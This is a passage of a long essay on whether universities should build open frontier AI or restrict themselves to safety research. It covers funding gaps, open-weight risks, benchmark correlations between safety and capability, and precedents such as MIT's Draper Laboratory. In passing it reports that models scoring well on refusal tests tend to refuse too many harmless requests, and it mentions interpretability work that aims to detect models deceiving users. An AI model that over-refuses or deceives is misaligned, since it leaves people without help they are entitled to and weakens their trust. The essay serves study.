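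Two non-profits are closer to what Konwinski described. In May 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) started using a new cluster to build fully open models for science (Ai2, *Open by design*, 2026). According to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), Current AI has $400 million committed to a free, public alternative to the big companies' models. Google's DeepMind is one of Current AI's backers.

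### The argument from concentrated power

Konwinski estimates that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, so only a few companies can train one. Those companies decide who may use their models and for what. Outsiders have to ask a company for access to check its claims about its model, and they can't afford to try different ideas for building AI at full scale. As a result, mistakes that the companies share or would rather not publicise may go unnoticed, and ideas that promise no revenue may never get a proper test.

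Konwinski's main example is Anthropic's handling of its Fable model in June 2026. *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent questions about biology or cybersecurity, and anything that looked like AI research, to a weaker model, Opus, without telling users. A scientist who tested Fable's knowledge of biology that month could have published results about Opus without realising it. Anthropic changed course after researchers complained. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

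Konwinski also argues that openness makes AI safer, because medicine and aviation improved when people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. This is persuasive when people are left to learn from an error, as aviation engineers do after a crash. But anyone who expects the first serious failure of a superintelligence to kill everyone can't plan to learn from it. The argument is better when applied to less capable models, where outside researchers could still find mistakes before such a failure.

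However, a university's own model would be of limited use for checking a company's. Researchers could use it to study how training data affects behaviour or to try a new design, but not to confirm OpenAI's test results for GPT-6. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* treats these needs separately, recommending public computing so that academics can build models, and access and resources so that they can audit the most important commercial systems.

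Konwinski's historical precedent is the internet, which stayed open because engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it. But copying a protocol costs almost nothing, and a good one can last for decades. Schneier points out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that a frontier model is expensive and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. A commons would have to keep paying for new models. Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, makes a related objection in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026). She would like an alternative to the big companies but thinks the open-source tradition doesn't fit AI. A volunteer can repair one line of a program on a laptop, but nobody can contribute a small piece of a training run in the same way.

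### Money, computing power, staff and data

Ai2's project has $152 million, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. If a frontier model cost only $1 billion, this would pay for about 15 percent of one. BCG (2026) compares the largest American commitment to academic computing, $457 million over ten years, to a few weeks of spending by one large cloud company. That comparison understates the gap. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, or roughly $600 million a day, which is more than the entire ten-year commitment.

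| Scheme | Money | Time Amazon takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's state and regional hubs | $100 million | 4 hours |
| Ai2's open models for science | $152 million | 6 hours |
| Current AI | $400 million | 16 hours |
| Largest US academic computing commitment | $457 million | 18 hours |
| Consortium of 15 universities | $1 billion | 40 hours |

The comparison exaggerates the difference in research spending, because Amazon also buys warehouses and rents much of its computing power to customers. Still, a frontier company can replace its chips far more often than a university can. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of researchers who need computing and the price of hardware are already rising faster than public investment.

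Switzerland's national AI initiative gives an idea of what a determined country can do. It started with more than 10 million hours of chip time, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, which equals six weeks' use of 10,000 chips. If each chip is about as fast as an H100 and runs at 40 percent of its top speed, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, more than three times what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. So a small country could have trained a model on the scale of one of the best open models of early 2025, if it had given up nearly everything else. But if the computing used in training runs has kept doubling every five months, a model of similar standing in late 2026 needs about 24 times as much as DeepSeek-R1, or nearly seven times the whole Swiss allocation. Scale has driven most progress at the frontier, so clever design is unlikely to make up the whole difference.

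Universities may find it as hard to hire staff as to get chips. Heath reports that ten years ago the leading labs paid researchers two or three times what universities did, and that they now pay more than ten times as much. Stanford HAI's leaders cite reports that Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth $100 million or more. The lower figure is about two-thirds of the budget of Ai2's entire project.

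A small academic team can train a useful model cheaply, though. Marin, a project to develop models entirely in the open, trained one with 32 billion parameters in 2025, and on most days only one person was keeping the run going, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 90 times as many, so Marin is weak evidence that one person could supervise a frontier-scale run, where far more can go wrong.

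Large models also fit badly with academic careers, because their papers often have hundreds of authors and a doctoral student needs to show which work was hers. Pooling effort into one shared model would make the best use of scarce money, but it would leave less for the unusual ideas that were a reason to build a commons. EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* (2026) reports that builders of open models discussed how to collaborate across countries without losing the diversity and competition among their projects.

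Companies also have data that universities can't easily get. Brookings gives the example of WhatsApp, whose users were sending around 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Universities and hospitals have different but valuable data. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, proposes that they pool computing power and learn from one another's records while each keeps control of its own. Several hospitals might then study a complication too rare for any one of them to study alone. That is a good argument for specialised medical models, which don't need to be near frontier scale.

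### Whether a commons would sharpen the race

According to the programmer Simon Willison, the 1,324 AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI were worried about intense competition combined with AI that speeds up AI research. Another developer near the frontier could add to that competition. Some sponsors would welcome it, at least between countries. NSF presents Ai2's project as a way to ensure American leadership in AI-powered research, and a vice president at the University of Kentucky described the new consortium in similar terms.

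Konwinski argues that a commons would not match the budgets of the largest labs and does not need to recreate them. He told Heath that the companies "fight in roads, we can fight in ditches," and he expects scarcity to push researchers towards things the labs overlook, such as new designs and ways of aligning and evaluating models.

A poorly funded laboratory probably wouldn't pressure OpenAI into releasing models sooner, but richer companies could still build on its discoveries. If the commons found a design as important as the Transformer, it would publish it, and companies with far more chips would gain the most capability from it. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) suggests that AI may be advancing more slowly because companies now publish less. A commons that revived open publication could speed it up again. Konwinski would count this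 as a success, since he told Heath that he worries less about safety than about who gets to define AI's future.

Schneier argues instead that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail financially, the US government should nationalise them and turn them into national labs under democratic control. Academics might then work on frontier models without building a competitor, but the plan depends on both companies failing and would give one government control of the technology.

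### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline temporarily, which Landay sees as a preview of how governments might use access as a bargaining chip. Andrew Ng argues in Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that such episodes push other countries towards open-weight models, because nobody can take the weights away once they have them. For the same reason, if someone finds a dangerous ability in an open model a month after its release, the developer can't withdraw it. Users can also train away its safeguards, much as further training restored some of Evo 2's missing knowledge of viruses.

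Landay replies that criminals can also steal or misuse closed models, and that outsiders may not notice when those models fail. In an earlier discussion of DeepSeek, a Stanford HAI faculty member argued that the best way to combat misuse is to give defenders open access to the tools attackers use. This works best where defenders can act quickly, as when a company fixes its software, and less well against a new pathogen, because producing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than downloading a model.

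How much danger a commons would add depends on which models are already available. Schneier thinks that open and Chinese models are only a few months behind the leaders. A commenter on Silicon Continent thinks the best Chinese open models are falling further behind. The commenter, who says they co-wrote a proposal for a public AI laboratory modelled on CERN, no longer favours a publicly funded attempt to compete at the frontier. A university model weaker than the existing open ones would add little danger, but it would also do little to make academics independent. If it were stronger, it would be the most capable model that anyone, including a terrorist group, could download.

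The commons could instead keep the weights private and let only approved researchers use them. That would break Landay's rule of full openness and give a public body the power to refuse access, a power he and Konwinski dislike companies having. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the body published its reasons for refusing access and let people appeal.

### Who gains from public money

Companies could use whatever the commons published, as they used FlashAttention. Konwinski doesn't want academic work to serve only to improve private firms' products, but neither he nor Landay proposes to exclude companies. Supporters can reply that hospitals and small firms would also benefit from the methods, though usually less than the companies with the most chips.

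Suppliers gain earlier, when a university builds its cluster. Noah Smith, who leads Ai2's open-model project, told Nvidia that his team can't build the models without computing power, which makes the company very important to them. Marin used Google's chips. The family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has donated $108.3 million of computing time to universities and research institutes, according to Observer's *The Tech Billionaires Funding A.I.’s Next Chapter on Campus* (2026). The foundation bought the time from CoreWeave, which runs on Nvidia technology and received a $2 billion investment from Nvidia in January. The gift may be generous, but it may also make scientists more dependent on Nvidia.

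The people involved have their own interests. Konwinski's companies may benefit from cheap open models. Percy Liang, the Stanford professor who presented his project as open development of frontier AI in *Marin* (Liang, 2026), also co-founded Together AI. A government that pays for a commons could ask someone not involved to judge whether it is working. Klosowski suggests that agreements for shared projects state in advance what each partner will receive, such as computing time or use of the finished model.

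Some governments and universities have chosen cheaper projects. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reports that Britain gave £60 million to laboratories at Oxford and University College London, recognising that it can't outspend large technology companies. In Canada, Mila and Mozilla are making software that helps hospitals and small firms run existing open models on their own machines. Mozilla contributed the first $5 million. The software spreads AI more widely without the cost of another frontier training run.

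### Access programmes

Universities can also accept access to companies' models, which costs much less than building their own. In October 2026, Meta (2026) announced $2 million for research with its models at five universities, an average of $400,000 each. That month, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science. Nvidia promised $1 billion of it, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The European Commission has started collecting similar pledges, including from Google DeepMind and Mistral, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

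A pledge doesn't guarantee that scientists can use what they receive. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026), a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined the public terms of ten programmes that offer academics AI models or computing power, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Lavinda had expected many hidden demands on applicants' universities but found only three across all ten programmes. Nine stated clearly who could apply. The terms were much vaguer about what happened after an award. Six programmes did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. For eight or nine, the terms did not make clear that a researcher could start the intended work without a further decision by her university.

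Lavinda's own experience shows how an award can go unused. She won a 25-seat workspace and wanted supervised students to use it with public or unrestricted information. The university required a review even for free AI tools, so she asked the information technology office for one. She got a ticket but no substantive reply in the next eighteen days, and she still had none when the paper came out.

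The evidence is thin. Lavinda used AI models to classify the terms in two separate passes, and the results matched for only five of the ten programmes on whether an award led directly to use. The count of eight or nine includes unclear cases, so it doesn't mean that most researchers were blocked. Eighteen days is also not very long for a university office. Even so, Anthropic's announcement of 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists doesn't show how many are in use. In Lavinda's case the obstacle was at the university, and a university that has trouble approving a free account would probably also have trouble managing a billion-dollar training run.

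### What researchers can check on a company's terms

Even a researcher who gets access to a model quickly may not get the kind of access her question requires. With an ordinary account, she can measure how often the model makes mistakes, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face-analysis software. She needs the model's weights to look for the causes inside it, and the training data to find out whether particular data caused a bias. She may also need enough computing power to retrain the model without that data. Landay adds that some behaviour appears only in large models, so researchers can't fully study new designs on small ones.

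The terms of access matter as much as the level. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that a company's terms of service can define which research it permits and when it may suspend an account. A company can cut off any critic, but one who depends on free credits has more to lose than one who pays. Independent testing would be easier, without universities having to train a frontier model, if researchers could choose their own tests, publish without approval and work on a fixed version of the model, with notice of any changes.

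In its study of Anthropic, METR learned things about the company's rate of progress that no university could discover by training its own model. But Anthropic had agreed to the study and could redact the evidence before publication. If a company refused to be studied, academics would need a law that gives them access.

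## Whether universities can do safety work without speeding up AI

A university that wants to continue AI research without training frontier models can do only the research that protects people and leave the rest to others. This is roughly what Nate Soares's request to researchers would mean for a university. It is difficult because somebody has to sort the projects before anyone knows what they will produce.

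### Differential development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, and that for a few technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He thought people have more control over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted to increase research on vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons as long as possible.

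Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology, and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. Someone else could accept his principle and still conclude that AI should slow down.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recommend this approach to governments and research funders and name three kinds of technology worth advancing. Co-author Anders Sandberg gives examples in a chapter of the same name. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing its source. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal. Defensive work suits a cautious university best, because better vaccines or better screening of DNA orders protect people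 from misused AI without improving any AI model.

The locks also show that a safety method offers no protection if people don't use it. Sandberg notes that the US military resented the locks and may have kept the codes set to all zeros for years.

The principle implies a test, which is that a project's protective gain must outweigh its acceleration. If the main danger is that powerful AI arrives before people can control it, both sides can be expressed in days. Suppose a project would make the necessary safety methods ready g days sooner if developers used its results, that they will use them with probability p, and that the project also brings dangerous AI h days closer. On average it helps if

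p × g > h

A project that saves safety researchers ten days and speeds up AI by one day passes if developers have a one in five chance of using it, but fails if the chance is one in twenty. Both g, the days saved, and h, the days lost, should count only what others would not have done anyway. Nobody can measure these numbers in advance, but the formula shows which ones a laboratory has to guess. A small acceleration can matter because it leaves less time for every other safety project and for anyone negotiating a treaty.

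### Why sorting is hard

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so he published it, and American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg asks what hope anyone else has of predicting how research will be used if Cold War censors missed this. He answers that prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as with research that makes a virus spread more easily. It is harder for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, but Sandberg still thinks the principle clearly favours safety methods over capabilities.

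AI safety methods pose an extra problem because many of them also make products more appealing to customers. The tendency to misunderstand instructions, which would be dangerous in a powerful model, also annoys users of weaker ones. Suppose a university group finds a way to tell when a model is inventing an answer. A company uses this in training, and its next model makes fewer mistakes. Customers then trust the model with longer tasks, and the revenue pays for more chips. Training on human feedback became part of commercial products in much this way.

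### What *Safetywashing* measured

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace arguments about which research counts as safety with a measurement. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results along which the models differ most. That score captured about 71 percent of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and −100 percent means it is reversed.

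| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
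| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By that standard, the first four safety tests are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined mostly tracked capability, so a company could train a bigger model and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They thought researchers applying for safety grants faced a similar temptation.

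How closely a safety measure tracks accuracy can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. If one model is right 90 percent of the time and assigns its answers 90 percent confidence, and another is right 60 percent of the time and assigns 60 percent confidence, they are equally well calibrated. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives the first an error of 0.09 and the second 0.24. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

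These results address only half of the test for a university project. They suggest which problems will go away as models get bigger, and so where academic work would add little protection. They don't show that safety research speeds up AI. A larger model may well avoid more misconceptions, but teaching a model to avoid misconceptions doesn't necessarily make it better at anything else.

The picture became more complicated when Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same kind, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. Models that did well on them tended to refuse too many harmless requests, a trade-off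 that capability doesn't explain. The researchers also found that one version of a bias test called BBQ mainly tracks reasoning. It asks, for instance, who is strong if Maria and John both go to the gym, and a model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or bad at logic. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined tests for AI agents, which act on their own using tools. In one test, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models tested. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests in their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared once they had 18 models. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is larger, but still too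 small for anyone to rely on the exact figures.

Some evidence suggests that safety can improve separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety training made agents considerably less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict.

### Three projects put through the test

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. If it succeeds, an inspector might detect that a model is deceiving its users even when its answers look fine, which testing from outside could not replace. Engineers can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses in a product. Ren and colleagues left the field out because it had no well-established tests, so they offer no measure of how closely its progress tracks general capabilities. A laboratory head therefore has to judge each research question separately. A student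 who looks for signs of concealment inside a model is probably doing protective work. Another student using identical tools might discover that a third of the model's layers can be removed without any loss of quality, which is capabilities research even if the project began as safety work. The protective gain also depends on whether a method that works on a small open model will work on a frontier one, and on whether a company will act on what it finds.

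A method for training models with less compute usually fails the test because it helps large companies far more than universities. If it cuts the compute needed by a tenth, a department with four chips gains the equivalent of less than half a chip, and a company with 100,000 gains the equivalent of about 11,000. This outweighs the best argument for such methods, which is that academics need them to run safety experiments on their few chips. An exception might be a method that reduces the compute needed for something only a cautious developer wants, such as training with differential privacy. That depends on whether the method works equally well for ordinary training, which the student who invented it may be the least able to judge.

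Of the safety work universities could do, tests for dangerous abilities seem least likely to speed up AI. WMDP, for example, consists of questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful to an attacker. Researchers use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. Because more capable models know more of the answers, a developer can't improve its safety score just by training a bigger one. Such tests may still speed up AI slightly, since a realistic set of hacking exercises can also serve as training material. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the exercises private and publishing only the results. It is less clear whether a bad result would stop anyone from releasing a model. If it wouldn't, the test would do little more than record how dangerous models have become.

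### The overhang argument

Some people think that slowing capabilities research would be dangerous. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains the worry using the example of a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban. When it ended, developers could train models with far more computing power than before, and capabilities might jump. The unused computing power is called an overhang. If this is right, it is safer to release capabilities gradually, so that people can adapt and safety researchers can study each new model.

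Critics dispute how large the leap would be and how much harm it would do. Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple possibilities. After a pause, developers could catch up to where they would have been, or they could resume at their old speed and stay behind by the full length of the pause. The outcome would probably fall somewhere in between. Full catch-up is unlikely because impressive AI systems attract researchers, and a pause would mean fewer such systems.

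*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that an overhang does most harm if developers use it up much faster than they would otherwise have made the same progress. It adds that a shortage of chips makes a sudden leap less likely. A commenter objected that if three generations of chips came out during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power after the pause.

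The two sides disagree about how much more safety researchers learn from improving models than from today's. Suppose developers stop for two years and then make up all the lost progress in six months. A dangerous model that would have arrived in 24 months now arrives in 30. Safety researchers get 24 months with today's models and six with rapidly improving ones, instead of 24 months with gradually improving ones. If a month with improving models is worth r months with today's, researchers get the equivalent of 24 + 6r months with the pause and 24r without it. The pause is better if r is less than 4/3, or less than 2 if catching up takes a year. Anyone who thinks researchers learn several times as much from stronger models will therefore oppose such a pause, even though it delays the danger.

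Another objection is that gradual progress may not give people gradual warning. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website for Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. Intelligence rose gradually from chimpanzee level to human level, but the consequences for the rest of the planet were not gradual.

The argument is weak against restraint by universities, because they don't control the supply of chips and companies would keep using those chips. If academics supply 4 percent of AI progress, as estimated earlier, then withholding all their work for two years and publishing it at once would cause a jump equal to about a month of progress.

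### Whether safety research makes deployment easier

Safety research could also do harm if it only partly succeeds. A company won't sell a model that obviously endangers its customers or its own staff. If researchers fix the obvious faults, the company releases the model with the less obvious ones still in it.

Suppose a model has an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and safety research would cut this to 4 percent. If the company would release the model with or without the research, the research halves the risk. If the company would release only the improved version, the research raises the risk from zero to 4 percent. The research therefore reduces the risk on average only if the company is more likely than not to have released the original. If the improved model's true risk is 6 percent, even though it appears to be 4, the chance that the company would have released the original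 must exceed 75 percent.

At present, developers seem likely to build more capable models with or without safety research from universities. Anthropic continues to do so even though Evan Hubinger, one of its researchers, has admitted that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Developers who don't wait for safety research won't get much encouragement from it. The argument that safety research encourages developers would become stronger if a law required proof of safety before release, because a reassuring but mistaken paper could then lead to the release of a dangerous model.

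Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, makes a broader case about companies in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. He thinks general methods for keeping AI safe can't catch up while other engineers keep making the systems more complex. He also argues that safety techniques help companies sell products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give others ideas. Managers can order safety staff to do different work, he says, and a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists and lobby politicians.

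Ellen had also complained to 80,000 Hours, which lists jobs at these companies. It replied that safety work there is not harmful on balance, and that for some people even a non-safety job at such a company could be the best career step. In its published advice, it said that a leading but careful AI project could do enormous good. It also said that advancing some capabilities might reduce risk, because the line between safety and capabilities research is "extremely fuzzy" and past predictions of which research would help safety had been poor. Ellen answered that any company that wanted to go faster could use this reasoning. He added that many people click through from the job board without reading the advice, where 80,000 Hours recommends great care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had questioned and kept most of the others.

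The blurry line between safety and capabilities work seems a weak reason to advance capabilities. If nobody can tell which capabilities work will help safety, a researcher who does some anyway will probably speed up AI without knowing whether the work will make it safer.

Some of Ellen's objections don't apply to universities. No manager can order professors to prepare a product for launch, and professors can publish unfavorable findings about a model that a company's staff might have to keep quiet. But companies can cite professors' favorable findings in their marketing and use their methods without hiring them. Professors have more reason to worry about a paper that makes models seem trustworthy than about one that shows where they fail.

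### What a laboratory head can do

The best time to review a project is before it starts, when changing it won't waste a year of anyone's work. The laboratory head can ask who would use the result first and whether larger models will solve the problem anyway. The group should also write down what it will do if a safety project turns up a cheaper way to train models. Someone outside the project, preferably someone who dislikes it, should answer these questions too.

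The decision to publish is harder, because other groups may be facing the same one. Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose ten groups have each found the same dangerous method, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A laboratory that is about to publish something risky should therefore ask other groups first, and give some weight to their decision not to publish. The same arithmetic helps protective projects, because only one funder has to recognize their value.

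Delaying a paper helps less often than one might expect. A one-off advance gives the field about the same head start whenever it is published, so publishing it a year late saves no time unless dangerous AI arrives during that year. To save time otherwise, the laboratory would have to withhold the method for good and hope that nobody else found it. But if a method would make everyone's research 2 percent faster, delaying it by a year saves about a week.

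Delaying publication is more useful for a paper that shows how to get around a model's safeguards. The laboratory can report the flaw to the developer privately and publish once there is a fix, as security researchers do with software. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because users already have copies. Sometimes the laboratory can publish the safety finding and leave out the code or the efficiency trick, although a competent engineer may reconstruct the missing part from a hint.

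Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing a different topic. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop their models from insulting customers, but weaker reasons to look for dangers nobody has complained about. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81 percent covered only risks that researchers had already identified and defined. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Ren and colleagues advise working on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow. Judging by their data, these would include flattery of users and knowledge of weapons.

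Checking whether safety tests measure what they are supposed to is another good topic for universities, and it takes little computing power. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of Nvidia H200 chip time, so a department with four of these chips could have done the computing in about 11 days. It is hard to see how their paper could speed up AI at all.

### Students who need papers

Withholding a paper harms a student's career much more than her supervisor's. If she writes four papers during her doctorate and has to withhold one, she loses a quarter of the record that employers will judge her by. She can lodge a dated, encrypted copy to prove later that she had the idea first, but a hiring committee can't assess a paper it isn't allowed to read. She may also have had the least say in the decision to withhold it.

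A supervisor who thinks a result might have to stay private should say so before the student chooses the topic, and give her a second project she can certainly publish. If the group does withhold a result, the supervisor can extend the student's funding and describe the work in general terms in a reference letter, though none of this fully replaces a paper.

A student who works on safety from the start gives up much less. Journals and conferences seem willing to publish such work, given how many safety tests have already appeared, and Sandberg observes that academic research follows funding readily, perhaps too readily. New grants for neglected safety problems would make those topics less of a sacrifice, but would also give any group with a faster training method a reason to call it safety research.

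## How universities have refused research, alone and together

A university can refuse some AI research in several ways. It can turn down a company's money. It can ban secret research, so that nobody on campus takes on work they can't publish. It can require a panel to approve certain proposals before work starts, and it can close a laboratory or hand it over to someone else. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried versions of all four with weapons research between 1969 and 1973.

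A ban on secret research could backfire with AI. Universities adopted such bans because they thought an open institution shouldn't build weapons in secret. But people who worry about speeding up AI mostly worry about published papers, and a laboratory that finds a dangerous method needs to be able to keep it secret.

### Academic freedom and the Kalven Report

The main obstacle to forbidding research is academic freedom, the principle that scholars may research, publish and teach without punishment from their own institution. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has defended it for more than a century. The AAUP's *On Institutional Neutrality* (2025) traces the American version to the years around 1900, when businessmen who had donated to universities wanted them to fire reform-minded professors.

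The best-known argument against collective positions is the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967). As protests against the Vietnam War spread, the university's president asked seven professors, led by the law professor Harry Kalven Jr., what part a university should play in politics. They reasoned that a university exists to discover and spread knowledge, and needs members who are free to disagree. If it takes a side on a public issue, they argued, it censures whoever holds the minority view. They concluded that criticism should come from individual professors and students, with the university serving only as "the home and sponsor of critics."

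The committee allowed two exceptions. A university should defend itself when society threatens free inquiry. It also has to act as an institution when it owns property or accepts funds, and in rare cases doing so might conflict so badly with "paramount social values" that the university should weigh the consequences. The economist George Stigler publicly dissented from the second exception. The chairman's son, Jamie Kalven, later went through his father's files and found that the geographer Gilbert White had argued instead that a university must consider the ethics of any policy that affects the wider community. The elder Kalven persuaded the committee to state the principle firmly and leave the exception to be defined in later cases. When students asked the university to sell its investments in companies doing business in Sudan during the killings in Darfur, John Hope Franklin, the committee's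 last surviving member, said the exception applied, but the trustees kept the investments.

The AAUP rejects the committee's main claim, arguing that whether a collective position silences anyone depends on how well the university protects dissent. It doubts that a university with a good record of doing so would stifle climate research by selling its shares in oil companies. It adds that the Kalven Report was itself a collective position with a public dissenter. It also argues that neither investment policy nor a decision to open or close a research centre is ever neutral. By that reasoning, a university takes a position whether it builds an AI cluster or refuses to.

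I find this convincing for money and buildings. A university that declines a partnership with OpenAI leaves its professors free to call the decision foolish. The Kalven argument is stronger against a rule that forbids a line of research, because a professor who thinks the danger is exaggerated would not only lose the vote but also have to give up her research. The AAUP warns that pressure to conform is usually worse within a department than across a whole university, and suggests anonymous votes on departmental statements. A computer science department that wanted to refuse frontier research collectively would need at least anonymous votes to protect its junior staff.

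### MIT and the Draper Laboratory

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for Apollo 11 and for the nuclear missiles on US Navy submarines. In 1969 protesters singled out its work on Poseidon, a missile that could carry several warheads, because they thought it would speed up the arms race.

That April they asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, for a moratorium on weapons research. He refused, but appointed a panel of students, professors and laboratory staff, and MIT accepted no new classified projects while the panel deliberated. The panel wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and shift it towards civilian work. MIT's executive committee then set its own rule, under which the university could still advance technology with military uses but would take on no new work designing weapons for deployment. A committee under the chemist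 John Sheehan, informally called the Morals Committee, spent the next academic year checking proposals against this rule. Doubts about compliance delayed the laboratory's proposal to design guidance for the new Trident missile.

In May 1970 Johnson announced that the laboratory could not meet the new standard and that MIT would give it up. It became an independent non-profit company, the Draper Laboratory, in July 1973. According to *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), many of the student activists had wanted MIT to stop the weapons research, limit it or turn it to peaceful ends, rather than separate from the laboratory.

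The separation did none of these. The Navy gave the laboratory responsibility for Trident's guidance in 1971, before the laboratory had left MIT, and deployed the missile in 1979. Morgan and colleagues list easier decision-making, without MIT's hierarchy, among the benefits of independence. The laboratory also stayed close to MIT. Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* reported in 1980 that a third of the laboratory's directors had MIT ties and that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there the year before. In 1983 voters in Cambridge, whose council had once regulated gene splicing, rejected a "Nuclear Free Cambridge" initiative by 60 percent to 40.

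Draper has designed the guidance for every ballistic missile the Navy has deployed on its submarines. It has also won a $2.2 billion contract to support Trident and begin developing the next generation. Defense Daily's *Contract Award* lists another $454 million for Trident guidance, partly from the 2026 budget.

MIT stopped helping to design these weapons, which mattered to people who thought a university shouldn't do such work. But the staff continued the work outside MIT, which could no longer oversee it. Sheehan's committee could hold up a Trident proposal only while MIT owned the laboratory. A university that turned its AI laboratory into a separate company would probably get the same result, and the company could also take investors' money. Closing MIT's laboratory would have disrupted the Navy's work more, though defence contractors could have hired many of the engineers.

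### Harvard and SCoPEx

The Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to release mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and measure how it spread and reflected sunlight. Their Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, would have helped show whether such particles could cool the Earth, an idea called solar geoengineering. Critics feared that the research would make people more willing to use the technology and less willing to cut emissions. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the project began in 2015, and foundations and philanthropists provided most of its money.

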